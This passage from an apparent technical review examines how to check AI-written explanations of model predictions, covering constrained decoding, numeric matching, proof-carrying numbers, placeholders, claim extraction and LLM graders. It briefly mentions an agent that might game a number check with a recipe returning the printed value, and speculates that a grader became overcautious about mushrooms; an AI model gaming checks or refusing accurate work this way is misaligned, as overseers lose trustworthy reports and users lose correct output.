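The loss in usable answers was smaller than this suggests. Without enforcement, many correct answers were in replies that software could not use, and only 12.0% of replies were both valid and correct. Enforcement mainly changed how replies failed, raising the share of replies that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%. This is worse for a system that replaces invalid explanations with a safe standard text, because the system can catch a malformed reply but not a well-formed wrong one.

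In Ray's other main test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scheduled meetings. All replies were valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement cut the share of correct ones from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the additional errors were wrong durations. In one, the model entered a requested 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes.

Nguyen and colleagues dispute that constrained decoding is to blame for such losses. If the schema allows the correct answer $Y^*$, its probability under constrained decoding is

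$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq P(Y^*),$$

because no $Z_t$, taken here along the tokens of the correct answer, can exceed one. In their experiments on eleven open models, enforcement did at least as well as free generation when the prompt and the expected format were the same. Restricting the permitted answers helped most, by up to 17.4 points.

The proof assumes that the model's reasoning before its answer stays the same. Ray's answer-only schema did not let the model write any reasoning first. That cannot fully explain Ray's results, because the scheduling prompt asked for only JSON anyway. Ray does not explain the wrong durations.

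Asking a model for a structured format may do more harm than enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that asking six open-weight models for a structured format lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Most of the recent closed models lost little or no accuracy from the request. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcement lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 25.3 points and Qwen3 8B's by only 1.2, so an average doesn't reliably predict the effect on a particular model.

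The difficulty of the task and the size of the schema also matter. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) had models solve hard mathematics problems inside a long schema, with fields for the known values, the approach and every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did as well as it did in free text. GPT-4o mini fell from 62% to 34%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53%, largely because its replies hit the length limit. Lee and colleagues found no loss for Claude Haiku 4.5 on mathematics with simpler formats, which suggests that Fan's schema caused much of the drop.

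Fan recovered about 80% to 87% of the loss in the two weaker models by letting them reason in ordinary text before producing the JSON. The equivalent for an explanation would be to let the model write its paragraph freely, then have code put it into the required field.

### From extraction and ordering to explanations

None of these benchmarks tests explanations of predictions. The Structured Output Benchmark required models to find facts in a text, and Li's benchmark required them to apply the rules of a menu. A model that explains a prediction, by contrast, gets the values and attributions in its prompt. The 83.0% therefore does not estimate value accuracy in narratives, which was higher for every model that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested.

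The error rate also depends heavily on the task. Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, had GPT-4o mini do five kinds of office work. Automatic scoring flagged possible errors in 642 of 1,194 valid replies when the task was to extract data from invoices and complaints, but in only 9 of 737 when it was to summarise a report. Summarising is closer than extraction to writing a narrative, but the scoring checked mainly for facts from the report and for unsupported content, so the low figure may not be much evidence about reversed directions.

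The basic limitation still applies, because it doesn't depend on the task. "Raised" and "lowered" are both valid words for a direction, and a sentence with the direction reversed is about as long as a correct one. Checking only the form would have caught none of the directions that GPT-4o mini reversed in its narratives.

Whether strict formats make narratives less faithful is an open question. Most of the tests used mathematics or puzzles, where a model needs room for intermediate steps, and a narrative based on a finished table probably needs less. Lee and colleagues tested writing and found that asking for LaTeX, a markup language for documents, lowered the quality scores of five models by roughly 5 to 16 points. Removing the markup left the scores about as low. But they did not measure faithfulness, and a short JSON wrapper is much less demanding than a LaTeX document.

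The risk is greatest for small models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends comparing the intended model's accuracy with and without enforcement before adopting a schema. A lender could do this by generating narratives for the same hundred past applications both ways and counting the reversed directions in each set.

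## How are the numbers in an explanation checked against the data?

A schema cannot establish whether a loan described as "36 months" was really one of 48. A numeric consistency check can, because it compares the figures in the narrative with the figures in the source record. In its simplest form, the check is a short program with three steps:

1. Find every number in the narrative.
2. Normalise each number by converting it to a standard form, so that "$1.5M" becomes 1500000.
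3. Search the source record for a value that matches.

The program rejects a narrative if any number in it has no match. In the faulty loan narrative, it would find 35%, 20% and 36 months. The first two match the predicted risk and the base risk, but nothing in the record matches 36, so the program would reject the narrative. It would miss the sign error and the rank error because neither involves a number.

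An explanation with no numbers passes the check automatically, and such explanations are common. When Klymenko had language models explain industrial alarms, two small models included a measurement from the evidence in only about 15% of their explanations, while the largest model did so in 65%.

### Finding the numbers

*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores document collections and writes reports on what it finds. Its rules for extracting numbers are typical. They define a number as a sequence of digits, which may include a minus sign, a currency symbol, commas, a decimal point and a suffix such as K, M or %. They tag years separately because "2018" is usually a date and not a quantity.

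These rules miss numbers written as words. The checker in *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), a study of software that rewrites AI text to make it seem human, also reads number words and compares all numbers by value. It treats "$1.9 billion" as equal to "1,900 million", and "3.5 percent" as equal to "3-1/2 percent".

Designers of a checker must decide whether a number expressed in a different unit still matches the data. The same checker counted a change from "two decades" to "twenty years" as an alteration because its rules treated any change of unit that way, but a second AI system that audited the results disagreed. Similarly, a lender would have to decide whether "a four-year loan" is an acceptable description of 48 months and, if so, program the conversion.

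Some numbers in a text are not data, such as the count in "Three factors raised the risk" or the numbering of a list. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a tool that checks the numbers in scientific papers written by AI agents. The tool skips whole numbers below 10 because most of them are counts or section numbers. This rule would be risky for explanations of predictions, where many inputs are small whole numbers. For example, it would have missed the error in the narrative that gave a pupil's score for going out as 5 when the record had 4.

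### How close is close enough?

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) defines four kinds of match between $\hat{v}$, the number in the text converted to the record's unit, and $v^*$, the value in the record.

- An exact match requires $\hat{v} = v^*$.
- A rounded match requires the two numbers to agree after rounding to $d$ decimal places: $\text{round}_d(\hat{v}) = \text{round}_d(v^*)$.
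- An alias match allows a permitted change of scale $s$, so that $\hat{v} \cdot s = v^*$. With $s = 12$, "four years" would match 48 months.
- A tolerance match requires $|\hat{v} - v^*| \leq \max(\delta, \rho|v^*|)$, where $\delta$ is a fixed margin and $\rho$ is a relative one. The text must also contain a qualifier such as "about".

A policy specifies which kinds of match count. Solatorio suggests exact equality for drug doses and rounding to one decimal for economic growth.

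With a rounded match, someone has to choose $d$. Klymenko takes it from the text instead. A number $x$ written with $d$ decimals passes if the record contains some value $a$ for which

$$|x - a| \leq \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 10^{-d}.$$

In other words, the written number may differ from the recorded one by at most half a unit in its last digit. Klymenko gives the example of a sensor level that moved by 7.43 standard deviations. An explanation could give that figure in several ways:

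| Written as | Decimals | Difference from 7.43 | Permitted difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Pass |
| 7 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.5 | Pass |
| 7.0 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.05 | Fail |
| 7.5 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Fail |

"7" passes and "7.0" fails because the extra zero implies a precision that the figure does not have.

Klymenko's rule is stricter than Solatorio's rounded match in one respect. Suppose the record has 5.7 and the policy permits rounding to the nearest whole number. Solatorio's definition rounds both the recorded value and the value in the text, so "6.3" would pass because both round to 6. Under Klymenko's rule, 6.3 fails because it differs from the recorded value by 0.6, and the permitted difference is 0.05.

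The program also has to adjust the permitted difference when it converts a percentage to a decimal. The text "35%" is precise to one percentage point, so after conversion to 0.35 the permitted difference should be 0.005. If the program bases the permitted difference on "35", which has no decimal places, it will be 0.5. A narrative could then give the applicant's risk as 80% instead of 35% and still pass.

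Some researchers allow much wider margins. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) accepted a difference of 0.001 or 5% when comparing the numbers in statistical reports. At 5%, a 48-month loan could appear as anything from 46 to 50 months. *MM-ReportBench* (Lin and Tang, 2026), a benchmark for reports that language models write from tables, allows a difference of two percentage points between a percentage in the text and one in a chart, so a chart value of 5% matches any figure from 3% to 7%.

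A margin of two points would matter little for the 35% risk in the loan case. But the credit history contributed only 3 points, so a narrative could report that contribution as 1 or 5 points and still pass. Both studies used these margins to score research systems. A lender that sends narratives to applicants has little reason to allow such margins, since the language model only has to copy the figures.

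Strict matching can work in practice. In *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026), a program checked the numbers in 300 narratives about healthcare companies' shares. A number matched if it equaled an input, a rounded input or the length of a list of inputs. All 6,252 numbers matched. The language model's instructions had forbidden arithmetic, and the program counted even a value multiplied by 100 separately, as "converted".

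### Figures that the language model has calculated

Without such a ban, narratives will often contain figures that are not in the record. For example, "The loan is almost three times as long as the average" is a fair description of 48 months against 18, since the ratio is 2.67. The record doesn't contain this ratio, so a search for 3 should find nothing. But the search might accidentally match the 3 percentage points by which the credit history lowered the risk. Either way, the result doesn't depend on whether the statement is true.

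To check a derived figure, the program has to repeat the calculation, so it needs the operation and the values used. It should not try every combination, because an invented figure could match one of the results by accident. Ten numbers form 45 pairs, and each pair gives a sum, a difference and two ratios, which adds 180 possible matches.

One solution is to limit the checks to a fixed list of operations. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system that recognises eleven kinds of numerical statement in scientific papers, including ratios, differences, column totals and percentages that should add up to 100. The system keeps a statement only if two extractors identify the same passage, kind of check and printed number. A separate function for each kind then does the arithmetic.

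Nguyen and Bagci instead require the writer to specify the calculation. For each number, the AI agent also writes a "recipe", a few lines of Python that compute the unrounded value from the raw data. The tool reruns the recipe when the agent edits the number and applies the same half-unit rule as Klymenko. For the loan, a recipe could look like this:

```python
def times_average(record):
    return record["loan_length"] / record["average_loan_length"]
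```

This returns 2.67, which rounds to 3, so "three times" passes. The word "almost" would need a separate rule, because a ratio of 3.2 also rounds to 3 but is not almost 3. The faulty loan narrative described its 36-month term as "twice the average". That phrase would fail because the recipe takes the loan length from the record, not the text.

The recipe must also read data files that already existed when the writing session began, and it may not contain the printed number as a constant or call a rounding function. These rules make it harder for the agent to cheat, for example by writing a recipe that just returns 3.

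Nguyen and Bagci compared recipes with a lookup of stored values. Agents that revised papers calculated many new results, and more than 80% of the numbers the lookup flagged in realistic edits were correct new results. The recipes also caught 12 of the 13 real errors, compared with one for the lookup.

A recipe can still calculate the wrong thing. One agent wrote that there were 14 data series, and its recipe did count 14, but two were variants of others, so the correct figure was 12. In the loan case, a recipe might correctly divide 48 by the average for all applicants, but the result would not support a sentence about approved applicants.

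Lin and Tang's benchmark checks numerical claims without relying on the writer's account of the calculation. It turns each claim into a question whose answer should be the claimed value. Three code-writing language models then answer the question independently by querying the source tables in SQL, a database language. A claim counts as verified if at least two of the three agree within 1%.

These models did not write the report, so they do not reuse the writer's mistaken formula. However, they work only from the sentence, and if it is ambiguous, all three may misread it in the same way. The method also needs several calls to language models for each claim, whereas rerunning a recipe needs none. It makes sense for Lin and Tang's tables, which have 21,200 cells on average. A loan record with a few dozen values rarely needs more than a ratio or a difference, which ordinary code can calculate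 in advance and add to the record for the language model to copy.

### Right number, wrong place

Suppose a narrative about the invented loan contained the sentence "The applicant has 48 months of credit history." The record does not give the length of the credit history, so the claim is made up. It would still pass, because the record lists 48 months as the length of the loan. Comparing units would not help, since both figures are in months. Klymenko acknowledges this weakness, and an audit of explanations that had passed the rule found numbers used for the wrong quantity.

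An invented number can also match by pure chance. Assume that a language model makes up a two-digit whole number, with all 90 values from 10 to 99 equally likely. If the record contains $k$ distinct two-digit numbers, the probability of a match is

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{k}{90}.$$

The loan record contains five such numbers once its fractions become percentages: 48, 18, 35, 20 and 12. An invented number would match one of them 5.6% of the time. A record for a model with 17 inputs could easily contain 30 such numbers if it listed averages and attributions beside the values, and an invented number would then match one of them 33% of the time.

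The real risk is probably higher, because language models do not pick wrong numbers at random. They may take a number from elsewhere in the record, such as the average of 18 months instead of the applicant's 48, and the lookup accepts any number in the record. Lin and Tang examined 200 reports by hand and found numerical errors in 38.5% of them. The wrong values were often off by a factor of ten or swapped between columns, and a lookup would accept the swapped ones.

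A wrong number is more likely to match something in a large source. Nguyen and Bagci altered every decimal number in a paper and searched for the altered values in the research data behind it, which can contain hundreds of thousands of values. Most of the altered numbers still had a plausible match.

In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three current models 540 questions about company filings to measure how often they give a number that appears in the source but refers to something else. For example, they asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive were held by the investment group Point72 at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing as the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

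The researchers judged each figure's value and binding separately. The value is right if the digits match the cited source and any arithmetic is correct. The binding is right if the figure belongs to the company, quantity, period, unit and scope that the sentence gives.

| Model | Value correct (%) | Binding correct (%) | Faulty claims with correct value but wrong binding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0 | 93.8 | 82 |
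| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8 | 94.7 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2 | 84.6 | 68 |

These models rarely miscopied digits, and most of their errors were ones that a check on values alone would miss. The last column partly reflects how the study classified errors, because it includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without most of those cases, the shares range from 54% to 72%. The task was also harder than explaining a loan from one short record, because the models had to find their figures among 2,163 documents and so had more opportunities to confuse one number with another.

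### Searching fewer values

A program can reduce accidental matches by searching only the part of the data that a sentence refers to. Jia and colleagues do this with citations. For each number in a report, their program first searches the sources cited in the same sentence, table row or list item. It then widens the search to sources cited elsewhere in the section and finally to those cited anywhere in the report. The number receives a tag with a score that depends on where the search succeeds:

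| Where the program finds the number | Score if the sentence has its own citation | Score if it has none |
|---|---|---|
| Source cited in the same sentence | 1.0 | (not possible) |
| Source cited elsewhere in the section | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Source cited elsewhere in the report | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The scores in the middle column are lower because a reader who checked the citation next to the number would not find the number there. A number gets 0.5 if it appears only in an earlier section or in the system's record of its own research. It gets 0.1 if the program cannot retrieve the cited source, and zero if it has no support.

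A report's score is the average score of its numbers. This average is useful for comparing systems but not for deciding whether to show someone a particular text. A report with ten numbers scores 0.9 if nine are perfectly cited and one is invented, or if all ten are in the sources but five have their citation in a neighbouring sentence.

Giving half credit to numbers from the system's own earlier text is also questionable. If the system invents a number in one section and repeats it in the next, the second mention scores 0.5. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), which describes software for AI trading agents, has stricter rules. Files that the model wrote or edited never count as evidence, even if their contents are correct. Each number must also match the calculation that the text refers to, so the same value from a different run is not enough.

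Even when the check searches the right source, the number it finds may measure something else. Jia and colleagues give the example of a claim that revenue grew 15%, with a citation to a source in which the number of users grew 15%. This claim would get full marks on the number check. They use a language model to look for such errors.

### Tying each number to a field

In a stricter method, called binding, the writer names the field that each number comes from, and the program compares the number with that field alone. An invented two-digit number can then match only one value instead of $k$, so the probability of a chance match falls to 1 in 90, however long the record is.

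An early version of this idea removes the number from the language model's output altogether. In Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, the model writes the name of a field wherever a value should appear, and a program fills in the value afterwards. For the loan, the model might write:

```text
The loan's length, {loan_length} months against an average
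of {average_loan_length}, raised the estimate most.
```

When the model writes a placeholder instead of a number, it cannot miscopy that number. Placeholders can also contain simple calculations, such as the sum of two fields, which covers some derived figures. If the model names a field that does not exist, the word "undefined" appears in the text.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's short biographies were about as good with placeholders as without, but summaries of basketball games were generally a little worse with them. In a user study, people needed 20% less time to verify a text when they could see which field each value came from.

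To test whether placeholders help most when the data contradict what the model learned in training, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write obituaries of famous scientists, some based on deliberately altered facts. The obituaries were about as accurate with placeholders as without. The researchers say this may be because the texts with placeholders contained slightly less information.

Three of the researchers judged the model's references to data fields in 20 basketball summaries and found that more than 99% were correct. For comparison, they wrote a simple program that searched the finished text for each field's value and linked every occurrence to that field. Its links were correct only 35% to 46% of the time, so a matching value was poor evidence of where a number had come from. The program would probably do better on a loan record, because basketball statistics constantly repeat the same small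 numbers.

With placeholders, the language model still chooses which numbers to report, and its choice can vary. When Fan and colleagues had language models select the values for a fixed template, repeated runs on the same data reproduced only 61.1% of the numbers. In their own method, "claim-locked reporting", code selects the findings and prints the figures, and the language model writes only short connecting passages. If a lender used this method, two applicants with identical records would see the same figures, but the narrative would be much closer to a template.

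### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, keeps the number in the model's output but attaches a tag to it. Under the Proof-Carrying Numbers protocol, the database supplies each value as a claim:

$$c = \langle \text{id}, \text{indicator}, \text{entity}, \text{time}, v^*, u, m \rangle$$

Here $v^*$ is the value, $u$ its unit and $m$ further details such as the version of the dataset. The prompt instructs the language model to enclose every number in a tag containing the claim's id. The software that displays the answer then looks up the id and compares the two numbers under the chosen policy. There are three possible results:

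- If the numbers match, the reader sees a mark showing that the number is verified.
- If the comparison fails, the reader sees a warning.
- If the number has no tag, it appears as ordinary text. Solatorio calls this a bare number.

In the loan narrative, "48" tagged with the id for loan length would get the mark, and "36" with the same id would get a warning. An untagged "36" would get neither.

Whether a number counts as an error can depend on the policy. Solatorio uses the example of economic growth in the Philippines in 2024, which was officially 5.7%. The paper's introduction treats an answer of "6%" as the kind of small deviation that can erode trust. In a later example, "6" is acceptable for the same figure because the policy allows rounding to the nearest whole number. Both treatments are reasonable, since 6% may be precise enough for a casual reader but not for an economist comparing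 two years.

A policy that requires an exact match can be too strict, because it flags reasonable rounding. The World Bank's database stores the growth rate as 5.69201612823412. In Solatorio's sample implementation, the model wrote 5.69%, and the software displayed a warning because the policy required an exact match. SHAP values also have long decimals, so a lender with an exact-match policy would have to round them before putting them in the source record.

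Solatorio proves several theorems about the protocol. The soundness theorem states that whenever the software marks a number as verified, the data contain a claim that the number matches under the policy. The fail-closed theorem states that a number is always unverified if it has no tag, has an id that does not exist, or fails the comparison. Both proofs are short because the software treats every number as unverified until a comparison succeeds.

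Another theorem states that the language model cannot give its own numbers the mark. If it writes a tick or the word "verified" after a number, the software ignores that text and computes the status itself. These guarantees all concern the display software and hold only if programmers have implemented it correctly. They do not make the language model more accurate.

Readers can still see unverified numbers despite the fail-closed theorem, because bare numbers stay in the text, where a correct one looks the same as an invented one. The protocol is therefore useful only if the model adds tags reliably. Solatorio writes that early experiments suggest "reasonable recall" but gives no figures. He leaves derived numbers for future work, so "almost three times the average" would remain bare. A lender could refuse to show any narrative with a bare number, but this would also reject some faithful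 narratives.

### Verified numbers in false sentences

The soundness theorem also does not guarantee that the model has chosen the right claim. The software compares the number with the field's value, but it does not compare the surrounding words with the field's name. Suppose the applicant asked for 48 months, but the model writes that the applicant asked for 18 and attaches the id for the average loan length. The number gets the mark because it matches that claim. The made-up sentence about 48 months of credit history would also get the mark if the model attached the id for loan length.

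A program can also try to compare the words. Zhu and colleagues did this with rules that identify which company, quantity and period a sentence refers to. Such rules are hard to write. When the researchers fixed the faults in theirs, Claude's measured share of correct bindings rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, even though its answers hadn't changed.

Some false or misleading statements contain only correct numbers in their correct roles. Fan and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study in which 10,041 connections between brain regions differed between people with obesity and people of normal weight. After the analysis took body mass index into account, only 8 of the differences remained. A report that gave only the first number would pass every check described so far, but it would give readers the impression that obesity has a large effect of its own.

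In the loan case, a narrative might claim that "a term of 18 months instead of 48 would have reduced the risk by 12 percentage points". All three numbers are in the record, and the model could tag each with the right field. But the 12 points are a SHAP value, not a forecast for a shorter loan.

An explanation can also make a much simpler error, such as getting the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose it says "The 48-month term lowered the risk" when the term raised the risk. The number is correct, comes from the right field and is described correctly, but the verb is wrong, and a numeric consistency check does not examine the verb.

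## How are claims about direction, importance and completeness checked?

To find a wrong verb, software has to work out what the sentence claims. Searching for "raised" and "lowered" is not enough, because narratives express direction in many ways. In the German Credit narrative about the 48-month loan, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the applicant's credit history "actually worked in your favor". This means the history lowered the risk, but the phrase contains neither verb.

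Comparing the whole narrative with a correct text doesn't work well either. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the language models' narratives scored 0.92 to 0.93 for similarity to narratives the researchers had written about the same cases. In the experiment with inverted attributions, the similarity fell by at most 0.011. The false narratives still named the same inputs and values, which largely determine the score.

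Two other methods check the claims themselves. In extraction, a language model turns the narrative into a table of claims, and ordinary code compares the table with the source record. In grading, a language model reads both the narrative and the record and gives a score.

### Turning a narrative back into data

The language model that produces the table of claims is the extractor. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave it the narrative, a description of the prediction task and a list of the prediction model's inputs. For each input that the narrative mentions, the extractor returns three items:

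- the rank, which is the input's place in the order of importance, starting from 0
- the sign, which is 1 if the input raised the prediction and −1 if it lowered it
- the value, or null if the narrative does not state one

The extractor is not given the SHAP values or the applicant's data, because it might copy the right answer from them instead of reporting the claims in the narrative. It needs the list of inputs to match "the 36-month term" to the loan length, and the task description to interpret a factor in the applicant's favour as one that lowers the risk.

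For the faulty loan narrative, the extractor should return this:

```json
{
  "checking balance": {"rank": 0, "sign": 1, "value": "low"},
  "loan length": {"rank": 1, "sign": 1, "value": 36},
  "credit history": {"rank": 2, "sign": 1, "value": null}
}
```

The code then compares each item with the record:

| Input | Rank: narrative / record | Sign: narrative / record | Value: narrative / record |
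|---|---|---|---|
| Checking balance | 0 / 1 | + / + | low / low |
| Loan length | 1 / 0 | + / + | 36 / 48 |
| Credit history | 2 / 2 | + / − | none / good |

The comparison finds the value error, the sign error and the rank error. It can also catch a correct number used in the wrong place. If a narrative gave the average of 18 months as the length of this loan, the extractor would return 18, which does not match the actual length of 48 months.

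### Scoring values

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use one formula for rank, sign and value accuracy:

$$XA = \frac{1}{n - n_\varnothing} \sum_{x_j \neq \varnothing} \delta(x_j, x_j^*)$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs in the narrative, $x_j$ is the extracted item for input $j$, and $x_j^*$ is the corresponding item in the record. The function $\delta$ equals one if the two match and zero otherwise. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for a null, and $n_\varnothing$ is the number of nulls. The faulty loan narrative has a rank accuracy of 1/3 and a sign accuracy of 2/3. Its value accuracy is 1/2, because the formula leaves out the credit history, for which the narrative gives no value.

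He and Martens adapted this formula but count a null as correct. Suppose a narrative covers four inputs, states values for two of them and gets one wrong. Under the 2024 rule, one of two stated values is right, so value accuracy is 0.5. Under He and Martens's rule, three of four inputs are free of value errors, so it is 0.75. In general, if a narrative about $n$ inputs states $k$ values and gets $e$ of them wrong, the two scores are

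$$1 - \frac{e}{k} \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - \frac{e}{n}.$$

Both rules allow the writer to describe a value as "many" or "some" instead of giving exact figures. But a narrative that states no values gets a perfect value score under He and Martens's rule and no value score under the older one. Van den Bulck and colleagues use the older rule, so their value accuracies are not directly comparable with He and Martens's.

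### Scoring the order of importance

Rank accuracy has a different weakness. Swapping any two inputs in an otherwise correct list of four lowers it to 0.5, because both end up in the wrong position.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues mention Kendall's tau as a possible alternative. This measure looks at pairs of inputs. It takes the number of pairs in the right order, $C$, subtracts the number in the wrong order, $D$, and divides by the total number of pairs:

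$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a complete reversal. If the true order is A, B, C, D, the two measures compare as follows:

| Order in the narrative | What went wrong | Rank accuracy | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C | The last two inputs changed places | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| D, B, C, A | The first and last inputs changed places | 0.5 | −0.67 |
| D, A, B, C | The last input moved to the front | 0 | 0 |
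| D, C, B, A | The whole order is reversed | 0 | −1 |

Rank accuracy gives the same score to a small ranking error and to a narrative that presents the least important factor as the main one, while tau scores them differently. Neither measure accounts for the size of the attributions, so a lender would need another rule for near ties, such as accepting either order when two SHAP values differ by less than 0.01.

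Average scores are useful for comparing language models, but a decision about one narrative depends on whether that narrative contains any error. Average accuracy can be high even when many narratives contain one. He and Martens had DeepSeek-V3 write 100 narratives, each about four inputs, and kept the worst of four runs as a starting point for their experiments. Rank accuracy was 90.0%, sign accuracy 95.8% and value accuracy 99.0%, but the extractor flagged at least one error in 31 of the 100 narratives.

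### How accurate are the extractors?

In one of two tests of their extractor, GPT-4o, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the four inputs in each table and had GPT-4o write narratives from the shuffled tables. They then compared the claims extracted from those narratives with the true tables. The check flagged all 60 narratives.

The other test used 60 narratives the researchers wrote themselves. The check flagged eight. Seven of these turned out to contain a real mistake or wording too ambiguous to judge, and one was faithful. The researchers assumed the other 52 were correct, because the check had missed no errors in the test with scrambled tables. On that assumption, the check passed 52 of 53 faithful narratives.

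Scrambled tables produce large errors. A random shuffle that changes the order of four inputs moves about three of them on average and often changes signs. The check flags a narrative after one mismatch, so it can miss many individual errors and still flag most narratives. If an extractor missed 30% of errors independently and each narrative contained three, it would miss all three in only 2.7% of narratives and have about a one-in-five chance of flagging all 60 narratives. The perfect result is therefore weak evidence that the check would catch a single subtle error.

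Later studies nevertheless rely on the 2024 test. He and Martens left false acceptances out of their study partly because the test had found none. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite it when they discuss the risk that their extractor misses errors.

Van den Bulck and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on ordinary narratives. They used a version of Grok 4.20 as the extractor because none of the narratives came from its provider's models, and language models tend to favour text from their own family. They checked its output by hand for 100 randomly chosen narratives, five for each combination of language model and dataset. The extraction was fully correct for 94. The six errors were three wrong values, one wrong sign, one wrong choice of the top three inputs and one missed probability.

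A narrative about three inputs contains about ten items to extract: three ranks, three signs, three values and the probability. The extractor made six errors in roughly 1,000 items, which is a low rate. But it got three of about 300 values wrong, or 1%, which is close to the 1.1% of values that Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to get wrong in the study. The numbers are too small for a firm comparison, but a value error reported for a very accurate model could easily be the extractor's mistake. The researchers checked by hand that the significant differences they reported between groups were not caused by extraction errors.

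During extraction, a model that associates long loans with higher risk may also misread a sentence saying that a long loan lowers the risk. If GPT-4o made this kind of error in 2024, some of the directions that seemed restored in the experiment with inverted tables were actually misread during extraction. The test with scrambled tables does not rule this out, because one detected mismatch was enough to flag a narrative.

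### When the wording is vague

Order of importance is hard to extract because writers often leave it implicit. He and Martens give the example of a narrative about a football award in which the lack of goals was the main factor, possession "only slightly improved" the team's odds, 13 attempts on goal gave "a minor boost", and 22 fouls "hurt their chances". The four factors came in the right order, but the wording could suggest that the fouls mattered more than the attempts, and the extractor reported a rank error. He and Martens call such narratives "arguably" faithful.

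Another narrative, about a school pupil, also mentioned the factors in the correct order, but it introduced the last and least important one with "most critically", and the extractor ranked that factor second. He and Martens accept this ranking because the wording would also mislead a reader. The two cases differ in degree, and code that numbered the inputs in order of appearance would pass both narratives.

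Stating each factor's rank explicitly reduces the problem. In another version of the football narrative, possession was "the second most impactful factor" and the fouls were "the fourth factor", and the extractor made no mistake. A lender could use a prompt that requires such phrases, although the text would then read more like a list.

Extraction can also vary between runs. He and Martens ran the same extractor twice on the same 100 narratives with the randomness setting at zero, and got 31 unfaithful narratives in one run and 30 in the other. Rank accuracies for these texts also differed depending on which language model did the extraction, so the researchers later combined the results of five extractors by vote.

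### Asking a language model for a grade

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, December 2024) describes a system in which GPT-4o writes a narrative from SHAP values and a separate call to GPT-4o grades it. The grader receives the SHAP explanation, a description of its format, the narrative and a rubric. It reads the narrative and compares it with the SHAP explanation in one step.

The rubric gives a narrative 1 for accuracy if all the values, contributions and directions it states are correct, even if it leaves out some inputs, and 0 otherwise. The system collects five grades for each narrative and averages them.

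Zytek and colleagues first asked the grader a simple question about how accurate the information was. With early versions of the prompt, the grader rejected accurate narratives for omitting some values and regularly overlooked wrong directions when the values were right. They added explicit instructions about both problems and asked the grader to reason before grading. They found that a two-point rubric worked better than a yes-or-no question.

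They tested the grader on 50 explanations paired with narratives they wrote and labelled themselves. Sixteen of the narratives were inaccurate, eight with errors in values and eight with errors in direction.

| Human label | Graded accurate | Graded inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (34) | 33 | 1 |
| Inaccurate (16) | 1 | 15 |

The grader agreed with the human label in 48 of 50 cases (96%), compared with the 68% it would have reached by calling every narrative accurate. However, the researchers had adjusted the prompt on these same 50 pairs until agreement reached at least 95%, so the 96% probably overstates how well the grader would perform on new pairs.

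The sample is also small, so one missed error in 16 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 30%. None of the planted errors concerned the order of importance, so the test doesn't measure how often such errors are missed.

### Larger files and odourless mushrooms

Zytek and colleagues used the grader on narratives in nine different styles. One style explained why a PDF file might contain malware, with phrases such as "the larger file size". In the two set-ups with the highest overall scores, every narrative in this style got zero for accuracy. The researchers think this may be because the grader was given the file's size but not the usual size of such files, so it could not confirm that this one was "larger". They suggest adding the usual size to the prompt. In the loan case, a grader can confirm that 48 months is long by comparing it with the average of 18 months.

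Another style explained predictions about poisonous mushrooms. In one case, the SHAP values for having broad gills and no odour were +0.06 and +0.15. The narrative correctly stated that both made the mushroom more likely to be poisonous, but the grader marked it inaccurate. Accuracy for this style averaged 1.76 out of 4. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training made GPT-4o overcautious about mushrooms.

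Another possible explanation is the grader's expectations. People associate poisonous mushrooms with a foul smell, so a narrative that treats the lack of odour as a warning sign sounds wrong even when it matches the record. If graders judge narratives by such expectations, they are least reliable when an attribution is surprising, and those are the cases where checking is most needed. A language model that reverses a surprising attribution produces a plausible sentence, and a grader with the same expectations may accept it.

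Explingo also adds its accuracy grade to grades for completeness, fluency (how well the text matches a desired style) and conciseness. Each grade is worth up to 4 points, so an inaccurate narrative can still score 12 out of 16. The narratives about PDF files averaged 10.8 despite getting no points for accuracy. A lender that used such a total would need a separate minimum for accuracy.

### Newer evidence on graders

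Researchers still use graders widely, but there is little evidence that graders check numbers well. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites 2024 research that found language models agree with people about broad qualities of a text but are weaker at verifying numbers.

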